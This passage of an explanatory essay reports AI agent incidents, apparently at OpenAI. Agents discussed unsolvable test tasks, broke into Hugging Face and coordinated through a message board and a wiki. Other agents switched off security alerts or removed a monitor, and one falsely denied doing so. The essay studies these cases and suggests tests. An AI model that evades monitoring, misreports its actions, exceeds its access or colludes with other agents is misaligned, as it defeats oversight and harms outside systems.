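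OpenAI's own analysis, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. By those figures, agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task that no model had solved as one that some model had. This is strong evidence that hopeless tasks were involved, though agents also worked longer on them and so had more time to find the message board.

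OpenAI also searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during training, and so had unauthorised messages between agents. The company believes the messages began when models carried over habits from tasks where they were meant to cooperate. To test this properly, it would have to train a similar model without those tasks, which would be expensive.

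Its repairs include rewarding models for stopping when a task is broken and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. The company also tested its safeguards on the incident in retrospect, and says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, so the result is weak evidence that the system would catch a different one. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* describes a similar check, in which OpenAI replayed situations where a model had misbehaved and found that updated safeguards caught significantly more of its misaligned actions. Such replays can show that a repair works on known failures, but not whether it causes new ones, as replacing every blank with twelve years could have done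 at the bank.

### The agents that weakened their monitoring

In October OpenAI disclosed two incidents that it couldn't explain. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent that had been told not to send messages on the company's chat app switched off security alerts on 3 October while repairing a testing system. Three days later another agent removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI had also seen agents start software with monitoring switched off in several cases.

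The company said it had no satisfying explanation, only two hypotheses. The agents may have followed their instructions too zealously, or they may have tended to avoid being monitored. The first agent might have treated the alerts as messages it had been told not to send. The denial in the second case is harder to explain as excessive obedience, though an agent can also give a false report because it has lost track of what it did.

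The right repair depends on which hypothesis is correct. Clearer instructions and tighter permissions might be enough for an overzealous agent, but an agent that avoids monitoring might find another way around them. The agents' records alone can't show which hypothesis is correct, because an agent could avoid monitoring without writing that it wanted to. An experiment might show this. OpenAI could give agents the same copying task 400 times, half with a safety monitor in the code and half with an equally inconvenient component unrelated to safety. If the agents removed the monitor 12 times and the other component 11 times, carelessness would be the better explanation. If they removed the monitor 12 times and the other component once, OpenAI should worry that they were singling out the monitor.

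The investigators of the July attack could look for patterns across hundreds of agents, but the October disclosure concerned only a few. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Admits Its AI Agents Disabled Internal Safety Alerts* reports that OpenAI was assessing the wider risks and planned stricter safety requirements. Tightening controls before the cause is known makes sense, since preventing an agent from switching off its monitor works for either reason. But the company would still need to find the cause to know what else such an agent might do.

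### Building on someone else's model

Most developers don't train the models they use. If a bank builds a lending agent on another company's language model, its engineers can see the instructions they wrote and the agent's actions, but not the model's training data or weights. They are in much the same position as the team in Anthropic's exercise that could only send the model questions.

Published documentation can help developers who don't know which faults to look for. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, the people who rejected the faulty model had been told what kind of fault to look for. A provider's list of known limits can likewise show the bank what to test. If the provider reports that its model often misreads dates in scanned letters, the bank can test it on 200 letters with known dates before relying on it to decide whether an illness explains a missed payment. A general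 statement that the model "may make mistakes" wouldn't suggest any particular test.

Incident reports can be even more useful because they describe the conditions in which something went wrong. After reading about the Hugging Face attack, the bank's engineers could give their agent impossible tasks, such as verifying an account that doesn't exist, and check whether it stops and asks for help. They could also check whether it obeys instructions from other agents. They can run both tests without knowing how OpenAI's agents broke in, so a provider can leave out the details that would help an attacker.

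The developer also needs to know how the provider ran its tests. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is reassuring for ChatGPT users, but a bank that replaces those instructions and software with its own can't assume that its agent will be equally safe, so it should repeat the test on its own system.

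Reports have to appear soon enough for other developers to use them. The technology news site TNW describes an incident in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack, in which agents coordinated through a public wiki. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident at first. An early report might have led other companies to check whether their own agents were leaving messages for one another. Public incident databases can help spread such warnings, but submissions are voluntary and usually omit sensitive evidence such as the agents' written reasoning. A developer may therefore learn from an entry what an agent did but not why, and have to test several possible causes.
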